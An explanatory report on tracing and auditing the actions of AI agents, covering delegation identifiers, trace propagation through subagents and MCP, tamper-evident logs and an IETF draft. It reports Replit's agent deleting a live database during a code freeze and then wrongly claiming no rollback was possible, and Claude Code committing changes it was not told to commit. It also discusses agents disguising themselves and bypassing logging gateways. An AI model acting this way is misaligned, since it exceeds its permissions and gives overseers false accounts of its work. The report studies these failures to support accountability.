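The added fields let someone investigating a deleted storage bucket go straight to the conversation in which the agent deleted it. Without those fields, the investigator would see a command-line tool using a role. The conversation, if it still exists, may also contain the engineer's instructions, which CloudTrail doesn't record. The "agent_evidence" field is worth copying in other systems because it lets a later reader judge how reliable the identification was.

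App Attest shows that the genuine helper read the variables, but not that the variables were accurate. Steele calls the detection best-effort, because a malicious agent could start the tool without setting the variables. An engineer who types a command into a terminal that an agent opened might also inherit the agent's variables and be mistaken for the agent. Steele didn't measure how often either error happens, and the code is only a demonstration written by an AI.

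So a record that names an agent is good evidence that one was involved, but a record that doesn't could come from a person or an undetected agent. That is tolerable for helping with day-to-day operations, which was Steele's purpose. It is more worrying if the company also uses the claim to control access. Steele mentions a rule that would let an engineer read certain files but deny them to the engineer's agent, and an undetected agent would be able to read them anyway.

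### Agents on other people's websites

An agent that visits a public website usually isn't using a credential that the site's owner designed, so the owner has to rely on what the agent or its operator chooses to reveal.

The simplest signal is the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to describe itself. An operator can put its agent's name there, but nothing verifies the text. An agent can present itself as Chrome, and another program can use the name of a well-known agent that sites tend to let in.

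Operators can also publish the network addresses their agents use, and a site can compare each visitor's address with the list. Addresses are much harder to fake than text. The method suits agents that browse from the operator's data centres, as in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. It doesn't help when the agent runs inside a browser on the user's computer, because the requests come from the user's connection.

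Signed requests avoid that problem. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme that an IETF working group took up in 2025, the operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key. The site can then verify the signature regardless of the address the request comes from. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 on ways for merchants to verify shopping agents cryptographically.

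A valid signature shows that somebody with the operator's key made the request. It doesn't show which of the operator's agents made the request or for which user, unless the request includes that information separately. If the agent runs on the user's machine, the key has to be there too, or the request has to pass through the operator for signing.

An agent may also provide none of these signals and look like an ordinary browser. The site can then only infer from the visitor's behavior that it is an agent.

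### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the assistant's activity by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome, and said it requires all agents in its store to act transparently. Amazon later sued, and a district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court thought Perplexity likely needed Amazon's permission, even if Amazon's customers had given theirs.

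On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as technically correct because users operate the tool. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

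Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, it might weaken a ruling that depended on the facts presented. Amazon now also relies more on contract law and less on the law against hacking.

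The appeals ruling interprets the word "access" in one statute. It doesn't establish which clicks the customer chose and which the assistant chose, so it isn't evidence of which of them made a particular purchase.

Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon evidently had some other way to recognise Muse, at least well enough to show users a message about an "unauthorized AI agent".

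Operators have a reason not to declare their agents, since a site can most easily block the ones that identify themselves. The site may have commercial motives for blocking them, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product doesn't look at advertisements. A site with few declared agents in its log may therefore still have been visited by many agents.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

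The most often quoted figures come from two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Both had sponsors that sell products for managing the identities of software and agents.

A survey commissioned by Strata Identity and released by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) on 5 February found that 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents back to whoever or whatever had started them, in all their environments. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* describes this ability as tracing an agent to "an initiating system or human", while Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes it as tracing the agent's actions to a human sponsor. An organisation that could trace an agent only to an automated scheduler would meet the first description but not the second.

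The figures for linking an action to an agent are somewhat better. The survey found that 21% of organisations kept a registry that let them do this in real time, 31% could do it afterwards, and another 32% expected to be able to within a year. These appear to be alternative answers to one question, and if so, about half of the organisations could already name the agent. Fewer could say who was behind it, as we would expect where agents use shared credentials. Strata reports that 44% authenticated agents with fixed keys and 35% with shared service accounts.

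Aembit commissioned the other survey, released on 24 March. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell AI agents' activity from humans'. Security Point Break (2026) gives the same figure for those that can't do so "very clearly". If the second wording is closer to the questionnaire, the 68% may include organisations that can usually tell. Of those surveyed, 43% used shared or generic service accounts, and 31% said agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity. More than half used workload identities for at least some agents.

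These surveys measure what people believe about their own organisations, and those beliefs can overstate or understate the problem. The sponsors benefit from results that make it look large, but an organisation may also think it can trace everything until someone tries and finds, as Hou and colleagues did, that the gateway missed nearly all the requests. A better survey would pick a few recent actions at each organisation and ask the staff to trace them.

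Independent research gives some support to the pessimistic reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* searched 89 sources for systems in which people could trace every consequential action to a human, limit it to what that human had delegated, and contest it later. It found few documented deployments that reliably did all three from end to end.

### The privacy cost

An agent that uses the same identifier across services also makes its user trackable across them. Flanagan argues that agents could expose more than ordinary web tracking does, because their requests can reveal what someone wants and under what constraints. Visits to several airline websites might each reveal that a person looked at flights, while a record of the person's instructions to an agent could reveal that they have a medical condition and are going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know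 about.

Good attribution records make this kind of profile easier to assemble. A permanent email address for each agent would let websites recognise the same customer without knowing the customer's name. Steele's records include a laptop's serial number, which is reasonable inside a company that owns the laptop but would be intrusive if every website received it.

One answer is to reveal less. Flanagan observes that a service can often confirm that an agent is authorized without learning who authorized it. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the minimum necessary data in a token, which they say may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous. The server could put a different random string in the "sub" claim for each service and keep a private list of which strings belong to whom. Some of the profiles that Prasad and colleagues define disclose only part of the delegation chain,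 or only the current actor.

Pseudonyms don't help much when the user has to log in to an account anyway, as on Amazon. Elsewhere they are a reasonable compromise, but they make an investigation depend on the authorization server's operator. The service can report that an agent acted for a certain random string, but only the operator can match that string to a user. If the operator has deleted the list of matches, or is in another country and won't cooperate, investigators can't identify the user from the pseudonym.

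Privacy and attribution don't always conflict. If the server used a new pseudonym for each delegation, a service could tell apart two jobs that the same agent did for the same user, which is often impossible with ordinary logs. The service wouldn't need to know who the user was, or even that both jobs were for the same person.

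## Carrying the delegation through orchestrators, subagents and tools

A credential identifies who is making one call to a service. One user request can lead to dozens of calls, made by several agents through several tools, and each call may use a different credential. To connect the calls, every component has to record an identifier and pass it to the next component. Many systems already do this with trace identifiers, which show which call led to which. An investigator also needs delegation identifiers, which show whose grant each call ran under, but these are much less common.

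### Following one request

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a `traceparent` header that travels with each request. The header contains a version number, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, a parent ID of 16 digits and two digits of flags. The trace ID stays the same for the whole run. The parent ID is the sender's ID for the call it is making, so it changes at every hop.

Suppose user-417 asks orchestrator A for a summary of customers with late orders. A starts two subagents. B looks up the customers and C looks up the orders, both through an MCP tool server called "records". If each component records one span per outgoing call, the headers could be:

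| Hop | traceparent |
|---|---|
| User's app to A | `00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-1a6f03c92be84d57-01` |
| A to B | `00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-2b90e4d17fc35a68-01` |
| A to C | `00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-2c47b8105de96f3a-01` |
| B to records | `00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-3b5d72f8a60c194e-01` |
| C to records | `00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-3ce1094ab7d2856f-01` |

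B's record of span 3b5d… also contains 2b90…, the number B received from A, and A's record of span 2b90… contains 1a6f…. An investigator can follow these references back to the user's app.

The records server receives only the last link in the delegation chain. Unlike a token with nested actors, the header doesn't identify anyone, so 3b5d… can't be interpreted without B's records, which trace the call back only as far as A. If A's spans are lost, the shared trace ID still shows that both tool calls came from the same run, but not who started it.

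The final 01 is a flag meaning the caller may have recorded the span, while 00 means it didn't. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is good enough for finding slow requests, but one missing span can hide the agent that chose an action, so attribution records shouldn't be sampled.

W3C forbids personal information in `traceparent` and in `tracestate`, a companion header for details specific to one tracing product. It also warns that a malicious caller can forge trace IDs that collide with real ones. A trace ID from outside the organisation therefore doesn't prove where the request came from.

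Baggage, a related W3C format that tools such as Dapr support, carries key-value pairs with the request. It could carry `delegation_id=del-2`. But any component that handles the request can change the baggage, and tracing software doesn't normally copy it into the spans unless configured to.

### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source standard for collecting traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one type of span for creating an agent and another, `invoke_agent`, for calling one. The `invoke_agent` span can hold the agent's ID, name and version, along with a conversation ID. These fields are required only when the information is available, so a trace can follow the conventions without naming any agent.

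Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, recommends that the calling agent record the `invoke_agent` span and that the called agent record its own model and tool calls under its own name. If the called agent crashes before it records anything, the `invoke_agent` span still shows that the calling agent called it.

Two of the fields are easy to misread. The sample value for the agent ID looks like the ID of a saved OpenAI assistant, which identifies a configuration rather than a running copy. The provider field may name the wrong company if a proxy forwards the request to another company's model, so OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the requested model, the responding model and the server address. None of the agent fields covers authority. TinyFish notes that the conventions identify the software but don't address the delegation that caused it to run.

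The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime, version 1.39 added MCP calls, and version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Existing software is supposed to keep using its old field names by default, so one trace can contain both `gen_ai.system` and its replacement, `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for only one will miss some spans.

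### Passing context through MCP and between agents

The version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dated 28 July documents where trace context belongs in a tool call. It goes in a field called `_meta`, inside the message itself. B's call might look like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "customers.get",
    "arguments": { "order_status": "late" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4f1c9a7be2d05836a1b7c4e90d2f6835-3b5d72f8a60c194e-01",
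      "baggage": "delegation_id=del-2"
    }
  }
}
```

OpenObserve points out that this works both for tool servers on the web and for local ones that exchange messages through a pipe and have no HTTP headers.

Both sides have to use the same key names for trace context. According to a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, the link could break if one side used `_meta.traceparent` and the other `_meta.otel.traceparent`. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* explains that version 2 of the official `mcp` package passes trace context on automatically, while version 1 needs patches to its private code on the server side. If traces stop at the tool server, an investigator should check which version of `mcp` the server was running.

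Agents in different organisations can call each other through the A2A protocol. A2A can use ordinary web requests, so the caller can send `traceparent` as a normal header. The receiving organisation may start a new trace at its boundary, which W3C allows, so the caller should also save the task ID that the other agent returns, since both sides will have it.

### An event schema that includes the grant

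Even a perfect trace doesn't show which of a user's delegations a call belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes an event schema that records the delegation directly, with one event per tool call. In the example, the user's grant to A is del-1, and A's grants to B and C are del-2 and del-3.

| Field | Value for B's call | Required? |
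|---|---|---|
| time | 2026-12-04T10:15:03Z | Yes |
| event_id | e-3 | Yes |
| delegation_id | del-2 | Yes |
| delegation_parent_id | del-1 | No |
| principal.user_id | user-417 | Yes |
| agent.agent_id | agent-b | Yes |
| agent.instance_id | b-07 | No |
| tool.name | records | Yes |
| tool.operation | customers.get | No |
| action.semantic | read | Yes |
| trace.trace_id | 4f1c… | No |

The parent delegation and the agent instance are optional, but a system with subagents should probably require both. Without the parent delegation, the event doesn't connect B's work to the user's grant to A, and without the instance, it doesn't identify which copy of B acted.

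The "semantic" action is a verb that means the same thing for every tool. The basic set is read, write, share and invoke, and an organisation can add others, such as delete. A fixed set of rules translates each tool's operation names into these verbs, so `download` becomes "read" and `addMember` becomes "share". The rules use the type of operation and resource, not the content, so they could assign the wrong verb to an operation with a misleading name.

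If a call arrives without a delegation, the event must be marked "unbound" or "unknown". The schema has no field for this, so implementers have to choose how to record it. The marker matters because a blank field is ambiguous. In *Cursor hooks intermittently emit empty conversation_id / session_id on tool-execution events*, a user of the Cursor code editor reports tool events with blank conversation and session IDs, even though they included the user's email address and the tool's input. Someone reading such an event later can't tell whether the call belonged to no conversation or the software lost the ID.

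Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes a commercial audit log with a similar problem. For some of Datadog's own agents, the log records both the agent and the "delegator", the user who authorised the action. Other agents and some types of action don't have these fields yet, and the log doesn't distinguish customers' own agents from ordinary use of an access key. When an agent acts for a user, the agent's details replace the user's in the normal user field, so a search for the user's ID in that field returns only what the user did directly. An investigator must also search the delegator field to find what agents did for the user.

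### The five invariants

Mishra and Sharad argue that adding a delegation number to each event isn't enough, because the numbers also have to obey five rules, which they call invariants.

| Invariant | Rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation consistency | One ID always refers to the same grant | Reusing an ID mixes the actions of two jobs |
| Authority–causality separation | A delegation can span several traces, and a trace can contain several delegations | The log misrepresents delayed work and new grants made partway through a run |
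| Lineage closure | A subagent inherits its parent's delegation or links to it | A search for everything done under a grant misses the subagents |
| Cross-system normalisation | Verbs and resource types mean the same for every tool | Each tool needs its own search, and the results aren't comparable |
| Binding integrity | Each ID is tied to an authenticated principal and to the circumstances of its issue | A compromised component can put its actions under somebody else's delegation |

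With lineage closure, the events that belong to a delegation $d$ are

$$E^*(d) = \{e : (d', e) \in R_{\text{auth}} \text{ for some } d' \in \{d\} \cup \text{Desc}(d)\}$$

where $\text{Desc}(d)$ contains every delegation that descends from $d$. A search for del-1 thus returns A's own calls and those of B and C. The rule would also allow B and C to inherit del-1 itself, but separate IDs preserve more information, because they distinguish the two grants even if B and C are copies of the same agent.

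### Why the gateway should issue the identifiers

A bug, a prompt injection or a compromised component could make an agent mislabel its own calls. Mishra and Sharad therefore have the gateway create or check each delegation ID, using the user and agent it has authenticated. They treat anything the agent adds as an untrusted hint. If the agent's label conflicts with what the gateway observed, the gateway's version is used, and the log can keep the conflict as a warning. A delegation ID that appears with two different users is another sign of a problem.

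The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now requires web requests to give the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can identify the tool being called without reading the message body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

The gateway still can't fully separate two jobs that one agent does for the same user. It can check that a delegation belongs to that user, but it can't verify which delegation a particular call was made for unless each delegation has its own session or token and the agent doesn't mix them up.

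The reported overhead is small. In Mishra and Sharad's test, the schema increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes. For a company that logs 10 million calls a day, that would add about 2.5 gigabytes a day before compression. The gateway needed an extra 0.01 milliseconds for a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. However, the test ran locally and produced only about 70,000 events, and Mishra and Sharad expect higher overheads in production. The latency figures also cover only processing time, so a gateway on a separate machine would add a network delay.

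### The request as a provenance graph

Traces and delegations still don't record how agents use data. A's trace shows that B returned something, but not that A used it in the summary. PROV, a W3C standard from 2013, can record that use in a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a prompt or a set of query results. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the user is an agent too.

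Here is the example request, with one arrow of the graph on each line:

```
A                --acted on behalf of-->   user-417
B                --acted on behalf of-->   A
C                --acted on behalf of-->   A
query customers  --was associated with-->  B
query orders     --was associated with-->  C
write summary    --was associated with-->  A
customer rows    --was generated by-->     query customers
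order rows       --was generated by-->     query orders
write summary    --used-->                 customer rows
write summary    --used-->                 order rows
summary          --was generated by-->     write summary
```

If the summary contains a strange claim, an investigator can trace the data back to the customer rows and then to B's query. From there, they can follow the "acted on behalf of" arrows through A to the user. PROV also allows each of these arrows to include the activity it applies to, which is worth recording because two jobs that A did for the same user would otherwise have the same authority arrow.

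*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It treats tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. "Write summary" could then become a model call that used a prompt containing the customer rows and generated a response. This would help trace a prompt injection to the document it came from. Souza and colleagues designed the extension for scientific workflows that run across edge devices, cloud services and supercomputers.

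PROV provides a vocabulary but leaves many decisions to the organisation. Mishra and Sharad note that their schema could be written as a specialised version of PROV. They add rules for who issues delegation IDs, how descendants inherit authority and what a missing record means.

### Where the link breaks

Each kind of break leaves a different sign in the log, and another record can sometimes restore the link.

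| Break | Sign in the log | Record that may restore the link |
|---|---|---|
| A queue drops the trace header | A trace with no parent starts in the middle of a job | A message number that both sides logged |
| A client retries a call | Two identical calls have different request IDs | The agent's transcript |
| Subagents share a session ID | Calls from different agents overlap in one session | A separate ID for each agent |
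| A subagent gets a new ID with no parent | A new conversation begins just after another agent starts a subagent | The text of the parent's instruction |
| Agents write to one history at the same time | The order of messages doesn't match their timestamps | The author of each message, and the message it answers |
| Agents communicate through shared memory | An agent acts on information that nobody sent it | The author, version and delegation of each memory entry |
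| A call bypasses the gateway | The tool logged a call that the gateway didn't | The token or network address in the tool's log |

If a request loses its trace ID in a queue, the standard tells the receiving software to create a new one. The request then looks like the start of an ordinary trace, or like a deliberate restart at an organisation's boundary. A missing parent is therefore a reason to look for a broken link, but not evidence of one. Most of the parentless calls that Dang and colleagues inspected had another explanation.

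A retry can make one decision look like two. Under the July version of MCP, a client that loses the response to a call must send the call again with a new request ID. If the first call went through, the tool may make two payments when the agent chose to make only one. The agent's transcript can show whether the agent decided to pay once or twice.

When several agents share a session ID, a log that identifies them only by that ID can't separate their actions. Nwaneri's *Who Said What to Whom* reports that an issue filed against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, described subagents sharing an ID in this way. Anthropic now documents an `agent_id` and an `agent_type` for events inside a subagent, which should distinguish the subagents in newer logs.

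Cursor has the opposite problem, because its logs split one conversation into several. Companies use Cursor's hooks, scripts that run at set moments such as before a tool call, to log what agents do. According to *subagentStart hook*, a bug report from June 2026 or later, the event that announces a subagent gives the parent's conversation ID twice. The subagent then works under a new conversation ID, and its events don't refer to the parent. A conversation with five subagents therefore looks like six unrelated ones. Cursor's staff confirmed the report and called the problem "a real gap", but gave no date for a fix. If only one subagent started at the time, its position in the log may be enough to identify the parent, but timing is unreliable when several start together.

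Another report, *subagentStart/subagentStop report 4 different id fields with the same session_id value*, adds that these events don't identify the user prompt that led to the subagent. So an investigator who finds the right parent conversation may still not know which instruction was responsible. *Session IDs*, from NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo software, describes a better arrangement, in which each agent's chain of reasoning has its own ID and can also include its parent's.

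Shared histories can make it hard to tell an instruction from an agent's own words. Nwaneri describes a developer who gave Claude Code an error message. Claude Code asked whether to commit some changes, the developer asked which changes it meant, and Claude Code began committing them. It later said that subagents had been updating the history asynchronously and that it had confused the order of the turns. Nwaneri thinks the issue about session IDs confirms this explanation, but that issue doesn't show what happened here, and a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. A better check would be to look for a message labelled as the user's that has no matching input in the application's log.

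When agents share memory, there may be no message to trace. B could save a note on Monday, and C could read it and act on it on Thursday under a different delegation. No call connects the two agents, so tracing software can't link their actions. The memory system needs to record who wrote and who read each version of an entry. If it keeps only the latest version, the note that C read may be gone.

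Calls that bypass the gateway produce no delegation event. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the events with a list of the tools that agents are supposed to use, since a tool with no events would stand out. But this won't catch a tool that receives some calls through the gateway and others directly. To find those direct calls, the investigator has to compare individual calls in the gateway's log with those in the tool's own log. A call that appears only in the tool's log may have come from an agent that bypassed the gateway, or from a person who was never supposed to go through it.

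## Keeping records that an outsider can believe

A company can have complete traces and delegation records and still not convince outsiders that they are true. A customer whose data leaked, an insurer or a court will want to know who could have written a false entry or later changed a true one, and who would have gained from doing so.

### Who wrote the entry

B's call to the "records" server in the previous section could leave four accounts of the same event.

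| Account | What its writer can observe | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Whatever text the model has in front of it | Anything, since nothing ties the account to the actual calls |
| The runtime's log | The model's full input, and each tool call before it runs | What a script does after the agent starts it |
| The gateway's log | Calls that pass through the gateway | Calls that take another route |
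| The receiving service's log | The request that arrived, and what it did | Who was behind the credential |

The agent's own account is useful as a lead, but it is the weakest evidence of what the agent did. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent admitted the deletion, but it also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. A single case can't show how often agents misreport their actions, but it does show that investigators should check an agent's confession as carefully as its denial.

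Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) argues that the best place to start recording is the runtime, the program around the model, because it handles everything the model receives and every tool call the model requests. The paper recommends saving the model's full input before each call, along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash can later show whether a copy of the input is the same text, but without a copy it reveals almost nothing about what the model read.

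A runtime can also produce a false record by accident. In Hou and colleagues' test, the gateway switched models, but the agent's transcript still named the original one.

The receiving service usually has the best evidence that a call happened and what it did. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want services to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The service often belongs to a different organisation from the operator, which makes its agreement with the operator's log more persuasive. Agreement between two copies of the runtime's log is much weaker evidence, since both would contain the same mistakes. However, a service isn't neutral if it might be at fault.

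### From a separate store to a transparency log

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the agent can't change it. Darinor suggests giving the runtime a credential that can add entries but can't read, edit or delete them, and giving reviewers a different credential. The agent must have no other way to change the log, so the log can't be kept in a database that one of the agent's tools can edit. If the company sets this up correctly, the agent can't rewrite past entries. An administrator still could, and a compromised runtime could still add false ones.

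A hash chain makes later changes visible. Suppose instance 4 of a company's agent emailed a payroll file to an outside address, and the log has three entries. Each entry stores a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous hash. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the instance number $n_i$, and keep the last three digits:

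$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + n_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad h_0 = 100$$

Someone then changes the 4 in entry 2 to a 9, to blame another copy of the agent.

| Entry | Action | Instance | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read payroll file | 12 | 712 | 712 |
| 2 | Email file to outside address | 4, changed to 9 | 988 | 993 |
| 3 | Close task | 12 | 928 | 963 |

Entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. Replacing that hash, 988, with 993 would fix entry 2 but break entry 3, whose stored hash depends on 988. To hide the change, the culprit has to rewrite every later entry as well.

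Anyone who controls the whole log can do exactly that, and the result is a valid chain that ends in 963. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain. An outsider can detect either change only with an independent copy of the last hash, 928, so the company should regularly send its latest hash to somebody else. (The toy function has a further weakness, since changing instance 4 to instance 1,004 gives 988 again. Nobody knows how to find such a match for SHA-256.)

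Suppose nobody tampered with the log, but a bug in the runtime made it record instance 9 from the start. The chain would still be valid even though the entry is false, and none of the other protections would correct it.

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the entry and that its contents haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the contents are true or that the date is right. A company that holds the key could sign a different version of the log a year later. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an agent that signs records to use a key tied to its workload identity, never a long-lived shared key. If a separate recorder signs, they want the record to distinguish the recorder from the agent it describes, because the signature is then evidence of what the recorder observed, not of anything the agent admitted.

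Remote attestation provides evidence about the software that produced the record. A protected part of the computer measures the software and signs the measurement. A verifier compares the measurement with known-good values and issues a result, which the company can attach to the record. An outsider then knows what software was running, and in what configuration, when the runtime wrote the entry. In the example, attestation would confirm that the genuine runtime wrote "instance 9". The entry would still be wrong if the genuine version contains the bug, even though the attestation is correct.

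In a mailing-list message, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Sato (2026) proposes a separate program, the "governance kernel", that would run in an attested environment and sign its own record of each session, independently of both the agent and the operator. That would make it much harder for a compromised agent to forge or drop its records. But attestation can't stop an operator from leaving the kernel off, so an outsider would also need assurance that the agent couldn't run without it.

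With a transparency log, the company registers each signed record, or just its hash, in an append-only list that others can check, and gets back a receipt. Such logs typically arrange the hashes in a tree, so a receipt for one record among a million needs only about 20 hashes. The receipt proves that the record existed with those contents when the company registered it, but not that the record was true or that the company registered everything. The log's operator can't show different histories to different auditors without risking detection. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a company delay registration until it has a network connection, which leaves some time to alter or drop a record before registering it. They also suggest registering with several logs where an auditor needs protection against a compromised one.

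### The IETF's draft architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft combines these protections with the delegation records described in the last two sections. In it, the user, the agent (including any subagent), and the external service or tool each record their own behaviour, and none of them has to rely on a central observer.

| Record type | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents |
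| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as an approval, a revocation or an expiry |

An "audit context" travels with the requests and links the records. It contains a trace ID, a reference to the previous event, and the chain of parties, such as `["user-123", "agent-42"]`. It could go in new web headers or in the access token. If the services don't need to match their records, the draft allows a different identifier for each service, which limits tracking of the user.

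The authorization transition is the least familiar type, and the draft's sample records show what it can reveal. In chronological order, they show an agent creating a calendar event at 10:00, giving a subagent permission to send email at 10:01, and getting the user's approval to write to the calendar at 10:02. The agent created the event two minutes before the approval, and no sample shows it receiving permission to send email. These are presumably oversights in an illustration, but an auditor who found them in a real log could ask why the agent acted before it had approval and whether it ever had the email permission it gave the subagent.

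The draft is less clear about who writes an action record. In one place the agent writes it, and in another the service makes its own record of each request, though "service record" isn't one of the four types. This ambiguity needs fixing because an outsider should trust an agent's record very differently from a service's.

One of the draft's use cases involves three agents. A user asks their agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but doesn't know which agent was at fault. With records from all three, the user could look for the step where the request changed:

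| Where the request changed | User's agent asked for | Agency's agent asked for | Airline's agent booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent | Business class | Business class | Business class |
| Agency's agent | A cheap fare | Business class | Business class |
| Airline's agent | A cheap fare | A cheap fare | Business class |

If the user's agent recorded asking for a cheap fare and the agency recorded a request for business class, one of the records is false, but signatures on the two logs don't show which. It would help if the agency had kept the original request signed by the user's agent, because the agency couldn't have forged that signature. Even if the records agreed, people could still dispute who was responsible, for instance if business class was the cheapest fare left.

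Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the parts collude. They also treat the alignment of the agent's model as out of scope.

### The November session and the overlap objection

The draft is an individual submission that expires on 11 March 2027. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked for a session to form a working group, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July without giving a reason in its public history. The session later took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Flanagan mentions the session in an article of 1 December but doesn't report a decision, so it is unclear whether a working group will follow.

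Overlap with existing groups was a concern from the beginning. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (May 2026) passed on a comment from Thomas Fossati, who saw considerable overlap with the groups for OAuth, workload identity (WIMSE), transparency logs (SCITT) and remote attestation (RATS). Fossati thought this was both good and bad, and advised telling those groups early. There is no evidence that the overlap led to the refusal in July.

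In their request to the IETF, the proponents listed the same four groups as working on overlapping technology, plus two that work on HTTP and Web Bot Auth. They said that only the data model for records would be entirely new, and that everything else would extend or adapt existing protocols. This seems reasonable, since the main thing missing is the connection between the groups' work. However, the architecture would then depend on several unfinished specifications.

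In another comment, Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked how to build a delegation chain when some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Agents that shop through a customer's signed-in browser are an obvious case.

### How long the records last

An investigator may have only a few weeks to ask for a model provider's records. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers whose terms rule out retention. A company that discovers an incident after 45 days would have only its own copy. It should base its own retention period on how long incidents usually take to surface, and keep the saved inputs as long as the hashes.

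The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The provider here is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

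These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even once the rules apply, a log could comply without identifying the agents in a delegation chain. Article 12 mainly describes what the logs are for, such as detecting risks, and lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require hash chains or signatures.

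### What a missing record means

If the gateway has no record of a call that B allegedly made on Friday, B may not have made it. It is also possible that the call bypassed the gateway, that the gateway's logging was off, or that somebody deleted the entry.

How much the gap tells us depends on how many such calls the gateway records and keeps. If that share is $c$, and the investigator gave the call a probability of $p$ before looking, then

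$$P(\text{call} \mid \text{no entry}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability that an agent made a call is 50% before anyone checks the log, an empty log lowers it to about 2% when the gateway records 98% of calls. With the 1.3% coverage of Hou and colleagues' gateway, it would fall only to 49.7%.

Even a high average can mislead. Requests that used subscription logins bypassed that gateway, so for them $c$ was 0 and an empty log was no evidence at all. Deletion is a problem for similar reasons, because someone who deletes entries will usually pick the incriminating ones. The investigator therefore needs to look for signs of what caused the gap:

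| What the investigator finds | Likely explanation |
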